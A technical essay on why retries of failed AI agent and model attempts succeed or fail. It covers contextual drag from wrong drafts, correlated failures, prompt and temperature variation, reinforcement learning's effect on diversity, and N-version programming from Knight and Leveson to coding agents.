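In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether much stronger models also do worse with a failed attempt in their context. They took problems that the best open models in their comparison solved only some of the time, and gave eleven models one or two of the wrong solutions. The prompt told each model to check these drafts before writing its own solution. Each model also attempted the same problems without a draft, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results, though they could explain those of the Verdent fit.

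The table shows six of the models, with scores averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

A wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by about three percentage points, whereas in Yang's fit, Verdent's success rate falls from 76% to 11% after one failure. Solving mathematics problems differs from repairing code, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that contamination explains most of the Verdent gap. The small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may also understate the effect of a model's own mistakes. The drafts they were given came from weaker open models, and a strong model may reject another model's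 error more easily than one it would make itself. These two models were tested only on mathematics, and the four sets contained only 60 problems in total.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, to study what the models took from the drafts. They wrote each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a model had seen a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, so the models were reusing parts of the failed approach even when they didn't copy all of it.

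Most models still did worse with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, and GPT-OSS-20B did much worse even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related pattern in seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. More than three quarters of their wrong answers repeated an error already in the context. Each question has three wrong options, so a single suggested error would match about a third of wrong answers by chance.

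Errors can accumulate over long tasks, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones. The task didn't depend on older turns, so the software could show Gemma3 12B only the most recent ones, and the model kept going longer. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier mistakes had this effect regardless of model size, but not when the models reasoned before answering. However, the models in the *Contextual Drag* experiments still did worse even though they also reasoned before answering. Reasoning may protect better against an error in a running sum than against a plausible but wrong solution.

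There is less evidence from agents that act in an environment. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the files and action history that a failed run left behind, without a rollback. Models that do well from a fresh start don't necessarily do well here, and GPT-5, which was comparatively weak on fresh terminal tasks, did much better in recovery. Letta (2025), a company that makes context-management software for agents, reports that agents performed worst when they received the full list of the failed run's actions. The files stayed damaged in every case, so this result is evidence about what an agent should see after a failure, not about the value of restoring the files.

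### Clearing the record or rewriting it

Yang advises clearing the context before every retry. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but the change must not consist of the failed action. The two conflict only when clearing the context would restore the exact state that led to the failure.

Yang's advice suits an agent that samples its output and has a reasonable chance of success from the restored state. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time from there and failed because of an unlucky choice, keeping the wrong attempt in the context helps little and may mislead the model. Restoring the conversation to a point before the wrong choice is enough, because the agent will probably choose differently on the next attempt.

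Gumaan's advice matters more when the agent nearly always makes the same choice. This can happen with greedy decoding, or at higher temperatures if a wrong interpretation has most of the probability. If the billing agent misreads the instruction 90% of the time and succeeds in 90% of the cases where it reads it correctly, a clean restart succeeds only 9% of the time. A test result showing the expected total might correct the misreading, but clearing the context would discard it.

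When failures are highly correlated, a failure record can be worthwhile even if it does some harm. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed about 211 tasks in an average run, and a clean retry would have recovered at most about 34. It never solved 147 of these tasks in twenty runs. If, for illustration, a failure record gave it a 20% chance on those 147 tasks but halved the number of recoveries among the rest, the retry would recover about 46 tasks. For an agent whose clean retries already recover most failures, halving those recoveries would lose far more tasks than the record could add.

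A system can also keep the information from a failure without keeping the failed attempt. In one method Cheng and colleagues tested, the model outlines a strategy before seeing the draft, then keeps only the parts of the draft that seem correct and useful. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised Nemotron-32B's score from 65% with the wrong draft to 92%, above its 80% with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 21% to 46% but stayed below its 59% with no draft. The method relies on the model's judgement of the draft and at least doubles the computation needed for the attempt.

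AgentRewind applies a similar idea to agents with short notes on abandoned attempts. A note should record what the agent learned from the environment, such as a test result, and leave out the failed call or patch. If the agent wrote the note from a wrong diagnosis, it could still do harm by passing that diagnosis on to the retry.

Even when the software removes everything else about the failed attempt, it should keep a list of actions that the rollback couldn't undo, such as emailing a customer, so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

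## Varying the attempt while keeping the same model

A clean restart gives the model the same context, so the latent success rate θ stays the same however often the system samples. The system can get a different θ only by changing something before it retries, such as the prompt, the plan, the available tools or the decoding settings. The new θ may be higher or lower. The change helps if the new θ is high in the states where the original attempt fails.

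### Drawing a new success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with half of the possible wordings of a task, and only 10% of the time with the other half. A system that picks one wording at random and uses it for five attempts fails all five in 29.5% of cases, nearly always because it picked a bad wording. If it picks a new wording at random for each attempt, the average success rate is still 50%, but all five attempts fail in only 3.1% of cases.

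Let μ be a state's success rate averaged over all wordings. The law of total variance splits the spread of θ into two parts:

Var(θ) = Var(μ) + E[Var(θ | state)].

The retry correlation is Var(θ)/(s(1 − s)) when every attempt uses the same wording, and Var(μ)/(s(1 − s)) when each attempt uses a fresh one. Rewording therefore removes only the correlation that comes from the wording. If a task is equally hard however it is phrased, rewording leaves the correlation unchanged. The same holds for varying the plan, tools or settings.

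In practice, a system usually starts with its best prompt and changes only the retry. Let θ₀ and θ₁ be the success rates of the original and the changed attempt in the same state, with averages s₀ and s₁. Then

P(retry succeeds, given that the first attempt failed) = s₁ − Cov(θ₀, θ₁)/(1 − s₀).

If nothing changes, this reduces to s(1 − ρ). The covariance can also be negative, meaning the changed attempt tends to do better where the original does worse. The retry then succeeds more often than its average rate, s₁.

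### Different words, different methods, different failures

The billing agent's second edit could use different variable names and comments from the first, which would change only the wording. It could store amounts as whole cents instead of decimals. That would change the method, but the program would still round each line before adding, so the same tests would fail. Or it could add the lines first and round once. Of these changes, only the last would alter the pattern of failure and so lower the covariance.

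A model can therefore produce many different solutions that all fail. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,000 competitive programming problems and compared the internal activations behind the models' solutions. The activations differed far more among failed solutions than among correct ones. The researchers also found no correlation between a model's pass@100 and its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

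Studies of the similarity between a model's answers face the same difficulty. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers at temperature 1 from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

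That baseline exaggerates the sameness. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. Neither study measured how alike human answers would be.

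Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, using 15 models and 12 topics. One rewording asked the model to think of the metaphor most language models would write and then choose a different approach. All five made the answers more varied as measured by embeddings. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to only 4.0 at most, an increase that could be due to chance.

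The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest rewordings, counting only the answers that a labelling model could classify. If that idea were the one that fails, a reworded retry would avoid it about 66% of the time instead of 52%. This is only an analogy, since a test suite can't check whether a metaphor is right.

### Why a model settles on one answer

Part of the sameness comes from training on human preferences. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to prefer the more typical answer, the one that a model without preference training was more likely to produce.

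Zhang and colleagues show what this does to a model trained on such ratings. Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

(original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Since γ is above 1, the likeliest answer gains probability at the expense of the rest. Suppose the untrained model misreads the rounding instruction 70% of the time, and raters cannot tell which reading is right. With γ = 3, the trained model misreads it 93% of the time. The effect is weaker where a test or an informed rater can tell the answers apart.

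Resampling can produce nearly the same answer every time. In one experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model was supposed to spread its answers according to a given distribution, such as a 30/70 split. At a temperature of 1, it gave its most common answer in 98.7% of calls on average. Changing the instruction could switch the dominant answer from A to B, but the model then gave B almost every time. More samples would hardly help a retrying system in this situation, though a new prompt might.

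*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that traced the narrowing of outputs to preference training. After that stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning.

### What a higher temperature changes

Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the billing agent's choice of reading depends on one token, with a 90% probability for the wrong reading and 10% for the right one, a temperature of 1.5 raises the right reading's probability to 19%.

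Raising the temperature also affects every other token. Suppose the agent must then write 200 tokens correctly, and each has a single wrong alternative and a 99.9% chance of being right at a temperature of 1. The agent gets all 200 right 82% of the time. At 1.5, each token's chance falls to 99.0%, and the agent gets all 200 right only 14% of the time. Its overall success rate drops from 8.2% to 2.6%, even though it reads the instruction correctly almost twice as often. If the software raised the temperature only while the agent reads the instruction, the overall success rate would be 15%.

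Real agents can correct some slips, and most sampling methods discard very unlikely tokens, so the actual loss may be smaller. Jiang and colleagues tried one such method, min-p sampling, which sets its cutoff according to the model's confidence. Even at a temperature of 2, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings published by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity, so min-p's failure to diversify answers is weak evidence about other ways to vary an attempt.

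Retries can also help without a high temperature, as they did at temperature zero in the SWE-bench runs by Bjarnason and colleagues.

### Rewording the prompt

Meyerson and colleagues' million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment shows that a few misread states can matter even when most errors are independent. In a preliminary test, they ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, the model's first two answers were both wrong at many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent, at least when the software accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting.

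Discarding such replies reduced the number of double errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The replies that pass the filter are right more often, even though the filter doesn't change the context.

One step still needed 18 votes. The software listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model took the first number as the top disk. It therefore tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of a full peg.

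Voting is especially sensitive to steps like this. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the wrong one wins with probability

(1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

At p = 0.999, this is about one in a billion, so a million such steps carry a total risk of about 0.1%. A single step at p = 0.6 carries a risk of 23%.

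Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to it, so that no single wording causes the same error every time, but they did not test this. At the step that needed 18 votes, listing the disks from top to bottom might have prevented the misreading. Varying the prompt in this way resembles data diversity in ordinary software. Reordering the files or examples in a prompt is another option that should leave the task unchanged.

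A paraphrase can also be too small a change. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrased versions of a request sometimes led to answers that shared whole phrases. A system that rewords the rounding instruction but keeps its ambiguity will probably get the same misreading.

### Listing alternatives before choosing one

When a model lists several answers in one reply, it can avoid repeating earlier ones because they are in its context, which is not the case for separate samples. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each. When asked directly to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. When asked for a distribution over states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave one close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text.

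In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Asking for too many answers in one reply lowered their quality. The probabilities may not be essential, since a plain request for all answers did about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). On a set of simple questions, with 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

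These experiments concern questions with many acceptable answers, so they don't show how often the method would help a failed agent succeed on retry. But a retrying system could use it for plans. Suppose the billing agent misreads the instruction 90% of the time. Five clean restarts would include at least one correct reading in 41% of cases. If the agent instead lists five readings first and tries each in turn, it will try the correct one whenever the list includes it. This example assumes that happens 80% of the time, but an operator would have to measure the actual rate.

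### Forbidding the failed approach

After a failure, the system can also tell the model to avoid the approach it just tried. This can work better than independent attempts, but only if that approach caused the failure.

Suppose the billing instruction can be read two ways, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it picks the right reading and never when it picks the wrong one. The table compares a clean restart with a retry that must use the reading the first attempt didn't.

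| Chance of the right reading | Share of failures due to misreading | Clean restart succeeds | Retry with the other reading succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9% | 89% |
| 50% | 91% | 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 53% | 81% | 47% |

In the first two rows, the retry succeeds far more often than the average attempt because the covariance is negative. In the last row, almost half of the failures were accidents after a correct reading, and forbidding that reading guarantees another failure in those cases. Switching to the other reading is better when the agent picks the correct reading less than about 76% of the time.

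The calculation assumes that there are only two readings and that the model follows the instruction. With more readings, the retry may replace one wrong reading with another. The prompt should also name the assumption to avoid, such as rounding each line, because if it forbids only the exact code of the failed edit, the agent can make the same mistake with different code.

### Reflection on the error

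Systems often ask the model to explain why an attempt failed before it tries again. Adding the explanation to the next prompt changes θ, but the same model writes the explanation and may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

One reply from the Towers of Hanoi run illustrates the problem. Only one move was legal, but the model listed three because it treated a disk that lay under another one as movable. It detected the contradiction, rechecked the positions of the disks, and wrote, "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think." Then it listed the same three moves again, chose one of the illegal ones, and ran out of tokens. Its checks failed because they all started from the same misreading.

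Reflection is more likely to help when it uses information that the first attempt didn't have. If the tests show that the billing program returned 10.02 instead of 10.01, the model can work out which order of rounding gives 10.01. Without such evidence, it is safer to ask the model for several possible causes than for one. The software can then test each in a separate retry. The prompt should still leave out the failed patch.

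### Does reinforcement learning narrow what retries can reach?

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises the average success rate, but it may also reduce the variety among attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version within 128 attempts.

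Lucky guesses could explain such a result if the checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. The original model had answered 25 of these problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The trained model's count was 23 out of 25.

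Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. They limit this claim to current methods, and they found that a model could learn new solutions from a stronger model's answers. Their results also come from 2025 models that mostly answered in one go, so they may not hold for newer agents that learned from long tasks with tools. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, an ordered series of problems, can take a model beyond its original abilities.

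For retries, the number of attempts matters more than whether the training adds new abilities. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lower it on another from 1% to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 44% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

An agent that can retry only a few times does better with the trained model, even though retries recover a smaller share of that model's failures. The narrowing becomes a disadvantage only when a system can make very many attempts and reliably recognise a success.

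Some training methods therefore reward a model for its success within k attempts. A small increase in a problem's θ raises its pass@k by

k(1 − θ)^(k−1)

times as much. With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at θ = 0.05 and 0.06 at θ = 0.5. The training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. Ordinary training for pass@1 values an increase in θ equally on every problem.

One version that Decugis and colleagues describe credits a correct attempt only if it is the sole success in a batch of eight. Most batches contain no success or more than one, so the model learns nothing from them.

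Decugis and colleagues explain that ordinary training narrows a model because correct solutions resemble one another, so reinforcing them concentrates probability on a few. Penalising failures more strongly kept entropy high, but pass@100 eventually fell anyway. Their method, FADE, adjusts the balance between reinforcing successes and penalising failures during training. They report that it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and diversity on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on competition mathematics. A model trained this way might recover more often after a failure, but pass@k on these problems doesn't show whether an agent would do so partway through a long task.

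### When a worse attempt is still worth making

One objection to all these methods is that they make each attempt worse. A higher temperature causes slips, and a model that may not use its preferred approach has to use one it considers less likely to work. As a first approximation, a change that lowers the average success rate from s to s′ and the retry correlation from ρ to ρ′ is worthwhile if

s′(1 − ρ′) > s(1 − ρ).

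At s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, an ordinary retry succeeds 45% of the time. If the change lowers the correlation to 0.3, the changed attempt breaks even at s′ = 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. By this estimate, it could succeed 26 percentage points less often on average and still recover as many failures.

That is too generous if the first attempt keeps the original prompt. The expression s′(1 − ρ′) describes a system that uses the changed prompt for both attempts. Such a system fails more often in easy states, where a retry is likely to work, and this inflates its recovery rate. If only the retry changes, the exact formula applies, with

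Cov(θ₀, θ₁) = ρ₀₁ √(s₀(1 − s₀) s₁(1 − s₁)),

where ρ₀₁ is the correlation between the outcomes of the original and the changed attempt. With ρ₀₁ = 0.3, the break-even point is about 0.81. A changed retry with an average success rate of 0.85 would recover 53% of failures, and the fifty-step chain would finish 9% of the time instead of 6%.

A prompt's average success rate matters less than its success rate in the states that need a retry. In the earlier example with 100 states, the agent always succeeds in 80 and succeeds half the time in the other 20. Suppose a changed prompt succeeds 85% of the time in the easy states and 65% in the hard ones. Its average is 81%, compared with 90% for the original, but it recovers 65% of failures instead of 50%. Its lower success rate in the easy states does no harm as long as the verifier never rejects a correct result there.

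An operator can test this by collecting tasks on which the normal prompt has failed once and rerunning each with both prompts. The prompt that solves more of these tasks is better for retries, even if it does worse on the whole benchmark.

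## Retrying with a different model or an independent implementation

Retrying with a reworded prompt still uses the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. A system can instead restore the checkpoint and call a different model, or run an independently written program for the same job. Engineers studied independent implementations long before language models existed, and researchers have now repeated the engineers' best-known experiment with coding agents.

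### When a weaker model is the better retry

The formula for a retry with a changed prompt also applies to a retry with a different model, and it takes only two steps to derive. Let model A make the first attempt and model B the retry, with average success rates s_A and s_B over the same states. Both succeed with probability s_A·s_B + Cov(A, B), where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of their outcomes. Subtracting this from s_B leaves the cases where only B succeeds:

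P(A fails and B succeeds) = s_B(1 − s_A) − Cov(A, B).

A fails with probability 1 − s_A, so

P(B succeeds, given that A failed) = s_B − Cov(A, B)/(1 − s_A).

Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time and has a retry correlation of 0.5, so retrying with A after it fails succeeds 45% of the time. B succeeds 80% of the time, and its correlation with A is 0.2. The covariance is 0.2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.024, so retrying with B after A fails succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.024/0.1, or 56%. The fifty-step chain then finishes 11% of the time instead of 6%. At the same correlation, B is the better choice for the retry as long as its average success rate is above about 72%.

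The table shows B's chance of success after A has failed, with s_A = 0.9.

| B's average success rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 82% | 75% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 72% | 63% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 43% | 29% | 1% |

The same correlation with A's failures reduces a weak model's usefulness for retries more than a strong model's. A weak model is therefore worth calling only if its failures are only slightly correlated with A's.

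If the verifier makes no mistakes, the order of the two models affects the cost but not the chance that at least one succeeds. Starting with B is cheaper on average if B's cost per attempt divided by s_B is lower than A's cost per attempt divided by s_A. In the example, B should go first if it costs less than 89% as much per attempt as A.

The success rates and the covariance have to be measured from the states that the system restores. If the checkpoint already contains A's misreading of the rounding instruction, B may adopt it, and the two models will fail together more often than they would from a fresh start.

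### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version on each input and uses the result that most of them give. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the experiment in a journal in 1986.

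Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a carefully checked reference program.

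Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In a first analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so similar teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

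The published failure counts also show which programs would have been good to retry with when another failed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. The table shows how many of those failures would have been recovered by retrying with some of the Irvine programs.

| Program used for the retry | Its own failures in a million tests | Share of version 8's failures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 0% |
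| Version 26 | 883 | 66% |
| Version 25 | 97 | 71% |
| Version 23 | 80 | 78% |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 89% |

Version 22 was a better replacement for version 8 than version 25 was, even though version 22 was the least reliable of all 27 versions and failed about a hundred times as often as version 25. Nearly all of version 25's failures were on tests that version 8 also failed.

Two programs can contain the same mistake and still fail on different inputs. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed together on only eight tests. In another case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the two possible arrangements. One program failed 231 times because of this, and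 another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed the study, and that it had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

### Hard inputs and deliberately different methods

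Programs by people who never communicate can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, built a model on this idea. Let φ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability φ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the chance that both fail is

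E[φ²] = (E[φ])² + Var(φ).

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. This is the hidden-θ calculation with programs in place of attempts, so again the correlation between failures can't be negative if both programs come from the same pool.

The model describes teams with a free hand, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own failure function, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

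E[φ_A φ_B] = E[φ_A]·E[φ_B] + Cov(φ_A, φ_B).

This covariance can be negative, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve dates and half involve parsing text. Model A fails 20% of the date tasks and none of the parsing tasks, and model B does the reverse, so each succeeds 90% of the time overall. After A fails, its own retry succeeds 80% of the time and an equally reliable model with independent failures would succeed 90% of the time, but B always succeeds. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extended the argument from a model of redundant hardware and also concluded that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

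Mixing methods has a modest guarantee even when nobody knows which inputs are hard for which method. The average of (φ_A − φ_B)² can't be negative, and expanding the square gives

E[φ_A φ_B] ≤ (E[φ_A²] + E[φ_B²])/2.

So trying each method once fails no more often than picking one of the two at random and using it twice, but it may fail more often than using the better method twice.

Language models from different companies are not clearly different methods in this sense. They learn from overlapping text with similar techniques, so the same inputs may be hard for them. A system could force a difference, for instance by requiring the second model to use another algorithm, but its designers would have to measure whether this changes the failures.

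### What correlated versions are still worth

Hatton responded to the negative results by arguing that versions don't have to be independent to be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that he also found correlated failures in a partial replication, but showed that several versions could still improve reliability in practice.

Knight and Leveson's own counts support him. An average version failed on about 702 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13, roughly 36 times the 0.4 expected if versions failed independently. Even so, if a perfect verifier had called in a second, randomly chosen version after every failure, that version would have recovered 98% of the failures.

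The 98% is an average that version 22 strongly affects. That program caused half of all failures, and at least 87% of its failures were on tests that no other program failed. For version 8, a retry recovered nearly everything or nothing, depending on which program replaced it.

Changing the input gave equally uneven results. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Ammann and Knight reran the programs from this experiment on slightly different versions of the inputs that had made them fail. The programs failed again in 0% to 99% of cases, depending on the fault.

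The main objection to multiple versions was cost. Littlewood and colleagues could not tell from public data whether companies would have done better to spend the same money on a single version. Boeing decided against separate versions for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that calling a second language model is much cheaper than hiring a second team. Cost is therefore a weaker objection now, but a mistake in the requirements still reaches both models.

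### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents. They combined five agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models, and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran a million random tests, as in the original experiment.

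Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. On 429 tests, at least two of the other 21 failed together, compared with the 115 tests expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger, and the program wrongly reports that they don't fit.

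The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. These percentages exclude pairs in which one program never failed, where switching programs would always have worked.

Ron and colleagues' voting results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. If one of these programs failed on such a test and the system replaced it with another of the 48 at random, the replacement would also fail about 36% of the time. Any Codex program that passed the entry tests would have recovered from the failure, because none of them failed later, but an operator could have learned this only by testing them.

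A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguous specification. It didn't say which of two equivalent ways to compare angles the program should use, and the two give different answers with rounding. Switching models is an unreliable fix for this kind of failure. If an instruction to round invoice totals can be read two ways, for example, a second model may well interpret it the same way as the first, and clarifying the instruction would help more.

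The experiment has only one specification and one program per configuration. It can't show how often a second program from the same configuration would have avoided the mistake, so it doesn't directly compare a change of model with a plain retry.

### Twelve models and 224 programming problems

Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from the same model with programs from different models. For each problem, every model wrote five programs for each combination of five programming languages and three prompts, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then combined the remaining programs by majority vote.

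An average program was fully correct 88% of the time, a three-program vote 90% and a five-program vote 91%. The researchers divided each gain over the average program by the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The table shows this fraction for three-program votes.

| What the programs have in common or vary | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
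| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Over all groups, the fraction was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, compared with 0.24 for five programs from one model. All twelve models benefited more from other models than from further samples of their own. Changing the prompt made little difference here, but groups with the same prompt could still contain different models, so the result doesn't show how much a new prompt would help a system with only one model.

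The gain from voting depended heavily on which models were combined. Votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs and 0.69 with five, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. The strongest models tended to fail on different tests from the others, while the weaker ones often failed together, for example by choosing an algorithm too slow for large inputs. In one problem, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from four models.

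Programs that failed on different tests sometimes had the same underlying fault. In a problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs produced 16 distinct patterns of failure. Most of the programs failed because they used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A retry with another such program might pass by luck on one input and fail on the next.

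The study did not include the largest frontier models, and its tasks came from programming contests. Contest problems have precise specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues argue that failures would be even less independent in ordinary software.

### Shared wrong answers and shared failures

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using records of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another 12,032. In the first set, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they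 came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already found that wrong answers were systematically related across models.

These percentages don't give the chance that B recovers A's failure. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If they share only ten failures and give the same wrong answer to all ten, their agreement is 100%, but B recovers 90% of A's failures. If they fail on the same 100 questions and choose their wrong answers at random, their agreement is at chance level, but B recovers nothing. Agreement on wrong answers matters more for voting and for systems where one model judges another's work.

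Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to the case where every retry fails. Twenty firms ranked job applicants, each with a randomly chosen model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The 20% is not an error rate, because some of these applicants may have been unsuitable and correctly rejected.

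The trend towards more similar mistakes appears in a second study. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not just their final choices. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

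This appears to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, whose strongest models had the most distinctive failures. But one kind of study measures whether models pick the same wrong option from a list, and the other measures whether programs fail the same tests. Errors in an answer key could also add to the trend, since two models that both give the right answer would then appear to share a mistake. Neither kind of study covers agents that retry partway through a long task.

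The Thinkingbox runs by Li and colleagues provide limited evidence on retrying agent tasks with a different model. Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 business tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, but the counts don't show how often it solved each one. If it solved each of the 116 only once in twenty runs, a single retry per task with Kimi-K3 would recover only about 4% of the 147 on average.

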